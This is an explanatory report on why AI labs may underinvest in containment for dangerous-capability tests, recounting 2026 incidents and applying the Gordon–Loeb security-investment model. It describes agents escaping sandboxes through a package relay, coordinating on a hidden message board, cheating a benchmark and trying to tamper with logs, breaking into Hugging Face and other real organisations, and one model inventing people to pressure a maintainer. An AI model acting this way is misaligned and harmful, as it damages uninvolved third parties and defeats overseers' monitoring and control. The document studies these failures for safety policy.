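# Why AI labs may delay investment in secure testing environments until an incident

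## Secure testing environments and what underinvestment means

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone build a biological weapon. These tests, called capability evaluations, take place in a secure testing environment, which combines isolated computers, network limits, monitoring, logs and staff and is meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside the test. In 2026 several of these environments failed, and models under test got into the systems of organisations unconnected to the testing. One explanation is that good environments cost a lot and earn a lab little, while outsiders bear much of the harm when a poor one fails, so a lab that follows its own interest will tend to put off building them until after an incident.

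### Why labs test with the safeguards off

Labs test models to decide whether to release them, and with what protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests. In 2025, for instance, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a test underestimates what a model can do, the lab may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

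Before releasing a model to customers, a lab trains it to refuse harmful requests and may add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. These safeguards interfere with measuring what the model can do. If it refuses to write an attack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. Refusals are also easy to bypass. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. A lab therefore wants to know what the model can do for someone who gets past the refusals, and the simplest way to find out is to remove them.

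OpenAI (2026) said it ran a test of hacking skill without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximal capability. The practice seems to be common. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, the US standards agency.

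With a model's safeguards off, nearly all the protection has to come from containment, the part of the testing environment that stops the model from reaching outside systems. A customer who asks a public model to attack a company must get past the model's refusals and then past the classifiers. In an evaluation of hacking skill, the tester has weakened or removed both, told the model to attack something, and given it the tools to try. The model works as an agent, which means it runs code, reads the result and chooses the next step by itself. Instructing it to stay within bounds is a poor substitute for containment. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, wrote for tests of this kind, cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards inside the model.

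### The parts of the environment and who supplies them

The core of a secure testing environment is a sandbox, a closed-off computer or group of computers where the agent's commands run. The model runs elsewhere. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a design in which the model requests a command and a controlling program outside the sandbox sends it in. Nothing runs inside unless the controlling program starts it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, divides its testing platform in the same way. According to METR's *sandbox network isolation*, a trusted program makes every call to the model and keeps the credentials for those calls out of the environment the agent can access. UK AISI concedes that a future agent might attack the controlling program from inside the sandbox.

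UK AISI rates a sandbox on three scales: which tools the model may use, how hard it would be for the model to break out onto the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strict on one scale and permissive on another.

The sandbox is only one part of a secure testing environment, and the lab does not always provide it. Some parts come from third-party evaluators, the outside companies and public institutes that build or run tests on a lab's models. The table shows who usually provides each part, though this varies from test to test.

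| Part | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computing | Runs the agent's commands on machines cut off from other systems and data | The lab, or the evaluator that hosts the test; UK AISI offers free software |
| Network limits | Block the internet, or open it only to approved addresses | The host of the test, sometimes with a software vendor's product |
| Live monitoring | Looks for unexpected activity so that someone, or a program, can stop the run | The host of the test, and the lab where the model runs on its servers |
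| Logs | Preserve a time-stamped record for later investigation | The same parties as for monitoring |
| Staff | Configure the test, watch it and shut it down | Each lab, contractor or institute hires its own |
| Review before a run | Settles whether the risk is acceptable | Senior managers at the lab or institute, with outside auditors as a check |

The fullest official description of these parts came in October 2026, when NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), operators should monitor the model, the test software, the host machine and the network, and keep the monitors and logs out of the agent's reach. They should also set tripwires, called "canaries", that reveal when an agent is outside its permitted bounds. Leaders should assess the risk before a run and let it start only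 when they are satisfied.

Logs matter more here than in ordinary computing because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators cannot count on reproducing an incident. This problem came up at a NIST workshop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* (2026). Staff matter because somebody has to notice the alarm and have the authority to act on it. For this reason, the Australian guidance includes rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

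Besides giving advice, public institutes share testing tools and run evaluations, though on a smaller scale than the labs. UK AISI has helped CAISI and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of its own by May 2026. But CAISI lacks the manpower, technical staff and computing power of the big technology companies, according to Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Most spending decisions therefore remain with the labs.

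### Realism against isolation

A model in a sealed sandbox can't search the web, download code or try exposed passwords as a real attacker can, so its score may understate what it could do outside. UK AISI built its own toolkit partly because existing sandboxes might run a model's Python code securely but cut the model off from the internet or file systems, and because testers find it hard to predict which tools a model will need. A bare, disconnected machine presumably also makes a test easier to recognise, which matters because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them.

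A test with internet access measures more but is also riskier. On METR's platform, operators can set the level of access separately for each task in an evaluation. METR's *hardening high risk evals* explains how to put a task under strict isolation and then, if the task needs it, open the sandbox to named addresses or to the whole internet.

Many tests will fall somewhere in between, and any access they allow needs to be secured too. OpenAI's environment for its hacking test gave the models no direct internet access but let them install software packages through an internal relay. This was a modest concession, since agents need to install software to do much realistic work. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the relay and used it to get out of the environment.

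A lab can also build a replica of the outside world, with simulated companies and networks for the model to attack. This restores some of the realism without giving the model access to real outside systems, but engineers have to build the replica and keep it convincing. Spending more therefore eases the trade-off between realism and containment, while a lab that spends little must choose between poor measurement and weak containment. Because poor measurement hurts the lab's own research and release decisions, whereas weak containment exposes outsiders, a lab on a tight budget has some reason to save money on containment.

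### Private loss, social loss and underinvestment

Suppose an old washing machine hose in an upstairs flat has a 1 in 50 chance of bursting before the machine wears out. A burst would do $1,000 of damage to the owner's floor and $9,000 of damage to the flat below. A new hose costs $100 and removes the risk. If the owner never has to compensate the neighbour, the owner's expected loss is $20, a fiftieth of $1,000, so buying the hose isn't worthwhile for the owner. But the expected loss across both flats is $200, which is twice what the hose costs.

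The $1,000 is the private loss, the part of the harm that falls on the person who made the decision. The $10,000 is the social loss, the harm to everyone including that person. The $9,000 difference is an externality, a cost that a decision places on people who had no part in it and are not compensated. The owner who keeps the old hose may be sensible, but the problem is that other people bear most of the loss.

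An escaped model can likewise harm people outside the lab. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the July 2026 breach to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not passengers. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents that four labs disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The writer co-founded a security company and has an interest in the subject, and the count doesn't measure how much harm each incident did, but it is enough to show that the externality exists. The lab also has losses of its own, such as the cost of the investigation, delays to research and damage to its reputation, and these may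 be large.

Unlike the flat owner's choice, a lab's choice is a matter of degree. Each additional sum spent on containment lowers the expected harm, usually by less than the previous one. One level of spending minimises the lab's own costs, which are its spending plus its expected private loss. The level that minimises everyone's costs is higher, because it takes into account the expected social loss. Underinvestment means spending less than this higher level. The economic argument predicts that a lab will fall short by the difference between the two levels, even if it manages its own risks intelligently.

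### Mistakes, surprises and underinvestment

A breach does not by itself prove that a lab underinvested. Even the level of spending that is best for everyone leaves some risk, because past a certain point another dollar of protection prevents less than a dollar of harm. A lab spending at that level will sometimes have an incident, while one spending far less may avoid incidents for years by luck.

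Some failures are honest mistakes. TechRadar reports that in one set of incidents at Anthropic, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines on the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. On this account, nobody left the connection open to save money. But spending affects how often mistakes get through, and it would have cost little to check before the run whether the machines could reach the internet. Such a mistake is weak evidence of underinvestment until we know what checks the parties had and why those checks missed it.

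Other failures come from risks that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI's models escaped through a "zero-day", a flaw that its maker did not know of and had not fixed, so OpenAI could hardly have patched it. But the general danger of models escaping was already known. UK AISI wrote in August 2025 that it was increasingly testing whether agents could escape their sandboxes, and in March 2026 it published a benchmark for that ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relates that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. That makes it hard to call the breach unforeseeable, though a missed warning can come from poor organisation as easily as from a small budget. The American and Australian guidance appeared only in October and November,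 so it is not a fair measure of what a lab should have known in July.

Better evidence of underinvestment would be a protective step that the lab knew about and declined, even though it cost less than the harm to everyone that the lab could have expected it to prevent. Outsiders will rarely find such evidence because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers keep much of the information about their risk assessments private.

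### The economic argument in outline

Bengio and colleagues describe the incentive problem as a market failure, in which firms pursuing their own interests leave society worse off than it could be. They say companies' incentives may not match the socially optimal level of risk reduction. Firms have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. They give the example of sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, which causes victims psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product. Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. Governments that treat AI as a strategic contest face a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues are undecided about liability. Victims can already seek compensation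 under existing law, but they may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

They published this in February 2026, before the breaches, and were writing about AI risk in general. Their points about third parties and competition apply fully to testing, but those about tracing and divided responsibility are weaker there than elsewhere, because a break-in from a test environment has identifiable victims, no customer stands between the lab and the harm, and the lab may hold logs of what its model did. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source about a week after the victim, the AI hosting company Hugging Face, disclosed the intrusion.

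Labs may underinvest in secure testing environments for five reasons. First, containment takes money and time. OpenAI said that its stricter controls after the July breach came "at the cost of research velocity". Second, containment offers little visible return, since customers don't see the sandbox and a test without incident looks much the same whether the environment was secure or the lab was lucky. Third, a lab that slows down to build secure environments may fall behind rivals that don't. Fourth, a lab that waits may learn which defences it needs, or that it could have done without them. Fifth, the penalties for failure are weak. Transformer reports that the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois touch on internal use but set no minimum standard for the quality of a developer's safety practices.

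High cost alone doesn't prove underinvestment, since many expensive things are worth buying. Cost and an externality together are enough to cause underinvestment, and low reward, rivalry and weak penalties make it worse. But these factors don't explain why labs would invest after an incident instead of never. The argument for that timing rests mostly on the appeal of waiting, which could tempt even a lab that expected to pay for all the harm itself.

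## The testing incidents of 2026

Most of the 2026 incidents became public between mid-July and early August, though some had begun in the spring. They took place at OpenAI, at a contractor that several labs used, and at a government institute, and their technical causes differed.

### Warnings at OpenAI from May

OpenAI's agents began getting around their network limits about two months before the July breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After working on the problem for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the internal relay that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a stray file on the relay. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file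 left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the relay became a message board. The agents did not have to break into the relay because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the relay to get onto the internet. At about that time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden access. A month later, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the relay. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the relay late on 4 July.

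Responders discovered that agents had taken over the relay only when they investigated the crash. OpenAI shut the relay down, withdrew the shared login from new work, blocked the flaw and reported it to the vendor. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the message board at the time and did not see the significance of agents communicating, although responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

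Agents had shown other signs of exceeding their limits. Before July, an OpenAI model built to work for long stretches had posted to public GitHub, a site where programmers share code, against its instructions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had recorded 44 cases of agents from leading developers going against what users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results. That total mixes escapes with ordinary cheating, and The Decoder reported it after the breach, so it is only weak evidence of what labs should have expected.

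One possible warning came to light too late to help. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government archive on 28 May and 9 June. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Transluce thought the activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute it to them. Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September.

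### The breach of Hugging Face

The hacking tests included ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had sandboxes, controls on outbound traffic and a tool monitoring its internal systems. But it ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its products, including the classifiers, the usual instructions to the model, and "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions before they happen.

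On 8 July, a day after the restart, agents were on the internet again. The next day, one broke out of its sandbox onto the host machine and got past the outbound controls by exploiting the relay. This time the agents got out through a different flaw, which nobody had known about.

The agents were looking for answers to the test and reasoned that Hugging Face was a likely place to find them. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and used these, along with flaws in the company's systems, to break in between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data and a range of internal credentials. The agents used a customer's account at another company to store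 material, and broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing firm. Modal said its platform was unaffected, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role the following day.

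The design of the test contributed to the breach. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Cheating also carried no extra penalty. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article relaying Fortune's reporting, University of Texas at Austin computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating.

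The main outside check on OpenAI's account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents were involved. He wrote that within four hours they developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

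Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, but their published report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, so what is known about the earliest warnings comes mainly from OpenAI itself, though a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on.

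### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had broken into outside systems, belonging to three organisations in total. All six runs involved environments belonging to Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for several leading labs.

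A misunderstanding had left the test machines online, while the models' instructions described the machines as offline. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products.

The most serious harm came from four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It broke in, extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but carried on.

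In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a widely used public software library. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real.

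The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the longest delay before detection was about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. By the time it published, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Other labs had used the same contractor. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. According to OpenAI (2026), the model also found and used credentials for the site, and Irregular had so far identified no damage beyond the site's own data. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company after a configuration error by Irregular. Google also disclosed a case.

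Irregular attributed the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to a single fault. In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether it had affected other clients. Irregular later argued in a post-mortem that these were not materially separate incidents because the activity came from one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Irregular's description is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. One fault does seem to have caused the disclosed incidents, but it harmed several organisations,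 and Irregular has not given a total.

### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because its staff wanted to know what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, including the ability to download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, across seven models, with the developers' classifiers turned off. The sandboxes were meant to protect the institute's other systems, and they did.

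In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on someone's vigilance. Anthropic's review, which the Associated Press timeline dates to 23 October, found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had started, even after Anthropic told it the developers were real.

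The institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the activity began. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute had no dedicated monitoring of the test itself, which might have caught the behaviour sooner. As at OpenAI, faulty tasks may have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so faulty tasks can't be the full explanation.

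Anthropic reported a smaller case in October. On 18 July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip for the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded to them. Totals for the year depend heavily on whether they include episodes like this. Financiarul, again citing Fortune, reports more than 100 incidents, over three times as many as TechRadar counted in disclosures by four labs.

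### Could ordinary security have prevented the failures?

Satya Thallam, a policy adviser, has argued that years-old security standards would have prevented the failures. This seems clearly right in Irregular's case. Testing whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet is an old idea, and it requires no theory of how advanced models behave. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Irregular has argued that existing tools suit this work badly because they flag the hacking that is part of the test, which gives the operator too many false alarms. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this was a problem to solve before selling a testing service.

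OpenAI has a better excuse, because its agents found a previously unknown flaw within days of the company blocking another in early July. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. One of the METR report's investigators, who studies such risks professionally, published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence. UK AISI, which specialises in measuring what models can do, did not anticipate how severe its own agents' behaviour would be.

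But good security practice has always allowed for unknown flaws in software. It assumes that some part will fail and tries to limit what an intruder can reach from there, which is difficult when many agents share one login. OpenAI acknowledges that fundamentals such as giving each user as little access as possible still apply. An unknown flaw also explains how the agents got out, but not why OpenAI took 11 days to notice, or why staff who had found a full takeover of the relay on 5 July were running hacking tests again on 7 July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise emphasizes missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance.

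OpenAI also already had a useful safeguard, a feature called auto-review. After the breach, it ran auto-review on records of the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that the feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Labs can justify removing safeguards that block the model, since they need an accurate measurement, but they can still use a reviewer that only watches and alerts a person. The false alarms that Irregular complained of would have been a real drawback, and any detector looks better when tried on a known disaster. Even so, this is one of the clearer recorded examples of a lab running tests without a protection it already had.

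UK AISI also had a safeguard that it did not use in its hacking exercises, the fine-grained network controls it already applied in all its other evaluations. It explains that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This seems the best way to reconcile Thallam's view with the opposing one. An open connection did less harm when models were worse at hacking. As they improved, familiar precautions mattered much more, and the people running the tests were slow to notice.

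### What the record shows about motive

None of these accounts describes a decision to save money on containment. The closest is OpenAI's statement that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as it then understood it. Two of OpenAI's decisions, letting the run continue on 27 June and restarting the tests on 7 July, do suggest that it preferred to keep work moving. It gives no reason for the advice on 27 June. It may have restarted the tests out of haste, or because it honestly believed the repairs had worked. A launch deadline is an unlikely cause, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Pressure to get on with research is more plausible, but this is a guess.

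OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned trouble inside its own systems. OpenAI says that its agents' actions against its own infrastructure, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert that began its response. This pattern would be consistent with a lab that protected itself and neglected outsiders, but most companies would show it too, since security teams mostly look for intruders on their own networks.

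Incentives alone don't easily explain Anthropic's conduct. Its review took a day to find breaches that had gone unnoticed since as early as April, and it could have run a similar search in May. No victim had complained, so it had little private reason to look, which fits the economic argument well. But Anthropic later did look, told the victims it could reach and published the results, when it might have kept quiet. Conscience or concern for its reputation may explain this. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the models' power. That theory is hard to reconcile with disclosures that dwell on the companies' own mistakes, and with Hugging Face announcing its breach before OpenAI did.

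UK AISI is the most useful comparison because it has no product to sell and no commercial competitors. It nevertheless gave powerful agents open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, relying on an outdated judgement about risk. Commercial pressure therefore cannot fully explain weak containment. Habit and the wish for a realistic measurement can evidently cause it too.

The comparison weakens the externalities argument less. The people who received the agents' messages and malicious code had no part in the test, and the institute had no more need than a lab to treat the risk to them as its own. The institute is also not wholly insulated from commercial pressure, since it aims to find dangers before models are released, and the labs decide when to release them. It did respond faster than OpenAI, but one case can't show that its public status was the reason. The alarm went off because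 an agent happened to use an anonymity network, about three days after the activity began.

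## What containment costs a lab and how much it pays to spend

Labs publish very little about what they spend on containment. OpenAI has disclosed the most, because it publicly described rebuilding much of its research environment after the July breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure.

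### What a lab pays for

Much of the cost is engineering time. OpenAI strengthened the sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code, removed shared services that agents might exploit and reduced accounts' permanent access. It also reviewed each paused research job to decide whether it could safely restart. Some of this work is a one-off expense, but staff also have to maintain the new environment and respond to its alarms. A top-priority alert now pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has not published a headcount or wage bill for this work.

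Isolated computing is another cost without a published figure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three barriers around models in training: sandboxes, virtual machines that separate the work from the physical computer, and network controls that cut an entire cluster of computers off from the internet. A sealed cluster probably costs more to run than an ordinary one, because staff must copy in the software and data the agents need, and other teams can't easily use its idle machines. OpenAI also now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. That may make some skills harder to teach, a drawback that wouldn't appear in a lab's spending.

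Monitoring is the only item with a figure for its overhead. OpenAI put it at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and said it varies substantially between workloads. Inference compute is the computing power used to run an AI model rather than update it. In August, the monitoring requirement covered tests and reinforcement learning that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The requirement also covered all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI was preparing for release.

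OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring applies only to the computing used by the work it monitors. If that work took up a quarter of the lab's computing, for example, monitoring would add 5% to the total. OpenAI did not give the actual share when it published the estimate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) instead describes a fifth of an advanced computing cluster going to monitoring other models.

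The cost may also have changed since August, because OpenAI has extended its monitoring. By late October it covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. To save computing power, OpenAI screens most activity with lightweight detectors and examines only suspicious cases in depth. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that Codex traffic and the most advanced reinforcement learning skip this screening and go straight to review by another AI model. Monitoring is therefore probably most expensive for some of the work that most needs it.

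In return, OpenAI gets much earlier warnings. When it replayed the behaviour recorded in July with its new monitors running, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent check has been published. It also reports OpenAI's admission that its monitors for misbehaviour were not running during the July tests. A real case in September is better evidence. When a model in training found a way onto the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The model still got out of an environment that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening, so the investment made detection faster but did not prevent every escape.

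Delay may be the biggest drawback of containment for a lab. Since the breach, OpenAI has paused some training more than once and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It acknowledges that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Mia Glaese, an OpenAI research executive, said the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

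The cost of a month's delay depends on how much more the new model would have earned than the old one, and on how many machines and staff were idle. OpenAI has published neither figure. The loss could be modest if customers buy the new model a month later, or large if they leave for a competitor. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold, so at least some of its computers were still doing useful work.

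Isolating and checking every test slows research even when nothing goes wrong. That delay discourages a lab from investing in containment, while the prospect of having to stop work after a breach encourages it. OpenAI's pauses are hard to classify as either kind of delay because it used them to build protections that it might have needed anyway.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives economists a standard way to work out how much a firm should spend on top of its existing protection. In its model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending, *L* is the potential loss and *z* is the additional spending. (Strictly, *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. The example below assumes that an attack is certain.) For a lab, a breach is a model under test reaching outside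 systems.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money reduces it to zero. One simple formula with these properties gives the remaining probability as *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. The firm's total expected cost is then its expected loss plus its spending:

*vL*/(α*z* + 1) + *z*

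As spending rises, the expected loss falls, quickly at first and then slowly. The total is lowest at the point where one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Differentiating the expected loss shows that an extra dollar prevents α*vL*/(α*z* + 1)² of it. Setting that equal to 1 gives (α*z* + 1)² = *v*α*L*, and solving for *z* gives the best level of spending:

*z*\* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α

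If *v*α*L* is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of loss, and the firm should spend nothing.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose that a lab's planned tests carry a 20% chance of a breach (*v* = 0.2), that α is 0.5 with money measured in millions of dollars, and that a breach would cost the lab $100 million (*L* = 100). Then *v*α*L* is 10, its square root is about 3.16, and the lab should spend about $4.3 million, which reduces the chance of a breach to 6.3%.

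Suppose the same breach would cost $1,000 million in total, including the lab's own losses. *v*α*L* is then 100, its square root is 10, and the best level of spending is $18 million, which reduces the chance of a breach to 2%. Raising spending from $4.3 million to $18 million would cost the lab another $13.7 million and prevent about $43 million of expected harm. But only about $4.3 million of that harm would have fallen on the lab, so it has no financial reason to spend the extra money.

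Next, suppose that each dollar spent on containment also causes delay that costs the lab a dollar. Each dollar of containment then costs the lab $2, so the lab stops when another dollar of containment would prevent less than $2 of loss. Its best level of containment spending falls to about $2.5 million. If the delay is also a real loss to society, the best level for society falls too.

| Whose loss counts | Delay caused by $1 of containment | Best spending on containment | Remaining chance of a breach |
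|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's ($100 million) | None | $4.3 million | 6.3% |
| The lab's ($100 million) | $1 | $2.5 million | 8.9% |
| Everyone's ($1,000 million) | None | $18 million | 2.0% |
| Everyone's ($1,000 million) | $1 | $12.1 million | 2.8% |

Without delay, the lab spends about 24% of what would be best for everyone, and with delay about 20%. The true gap may be wider, because society doesn't lose everything the lab loses by being late. A customer who switches to a competitor, for example, still gets a product. The more this happens, the closer the best level of spending for everyone stays to $18 million, while the lab's own choice still falls to $2.5 million.

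In the example, a lab that faces no delay would spend nothing on containment if it expected a breach to cost it $10 million or less. Delay doubles that threshold to $20 million.

Large upfront costs could further discourage a lab from investing in containment. The formula assumes that even a small sum buys some protection, but a lab can't buy a tenth of an isolated cluster. In the example without delay, spending $4.3 million leaves the lab about $9.4 million better off than spending nothing. If it had to pay $10 million for a cluster before any of its other spending had an effect, it would do better to buy no containment. Society would still be about $152 million better off if the lab bought the cluster and then spent the best amount. Gordon and Loeb note that a large enough fixed cost would stop a firm from investing.

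### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb are best known for finding an upper limit on how much a firm should spend on security. In the two families of formulas they studied for the remaining probability of a breach, including the one above, the best level of spending is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of *vL*, the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing more. The limit is lower for the formula in the example. There, the best level of spending as a share of the expected loss is (*u* − 1)/*u*², where *u* is √(*v*α*L*), and this is never more than a quarter. The lab in the example spends 22% of its $20 million expected loss.

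Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) found a similar ceiling in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. Counting outsiders' losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected value of those losses. In the example, outsiders' expected loss is $180 million, so the increase can be at most about $66 million. The actual increase is $13.7 million. Even when outsiders bear most of the harm, the spending a lab leaves out can be small compared with the harm it would prevent.

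The 37% rule, which a lab might use to defend a modest budget, doesn't always hold. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it applied to every formula that met their assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet those assumptions but where the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical assumption about smoothness, he found cases where it is close to 100%.

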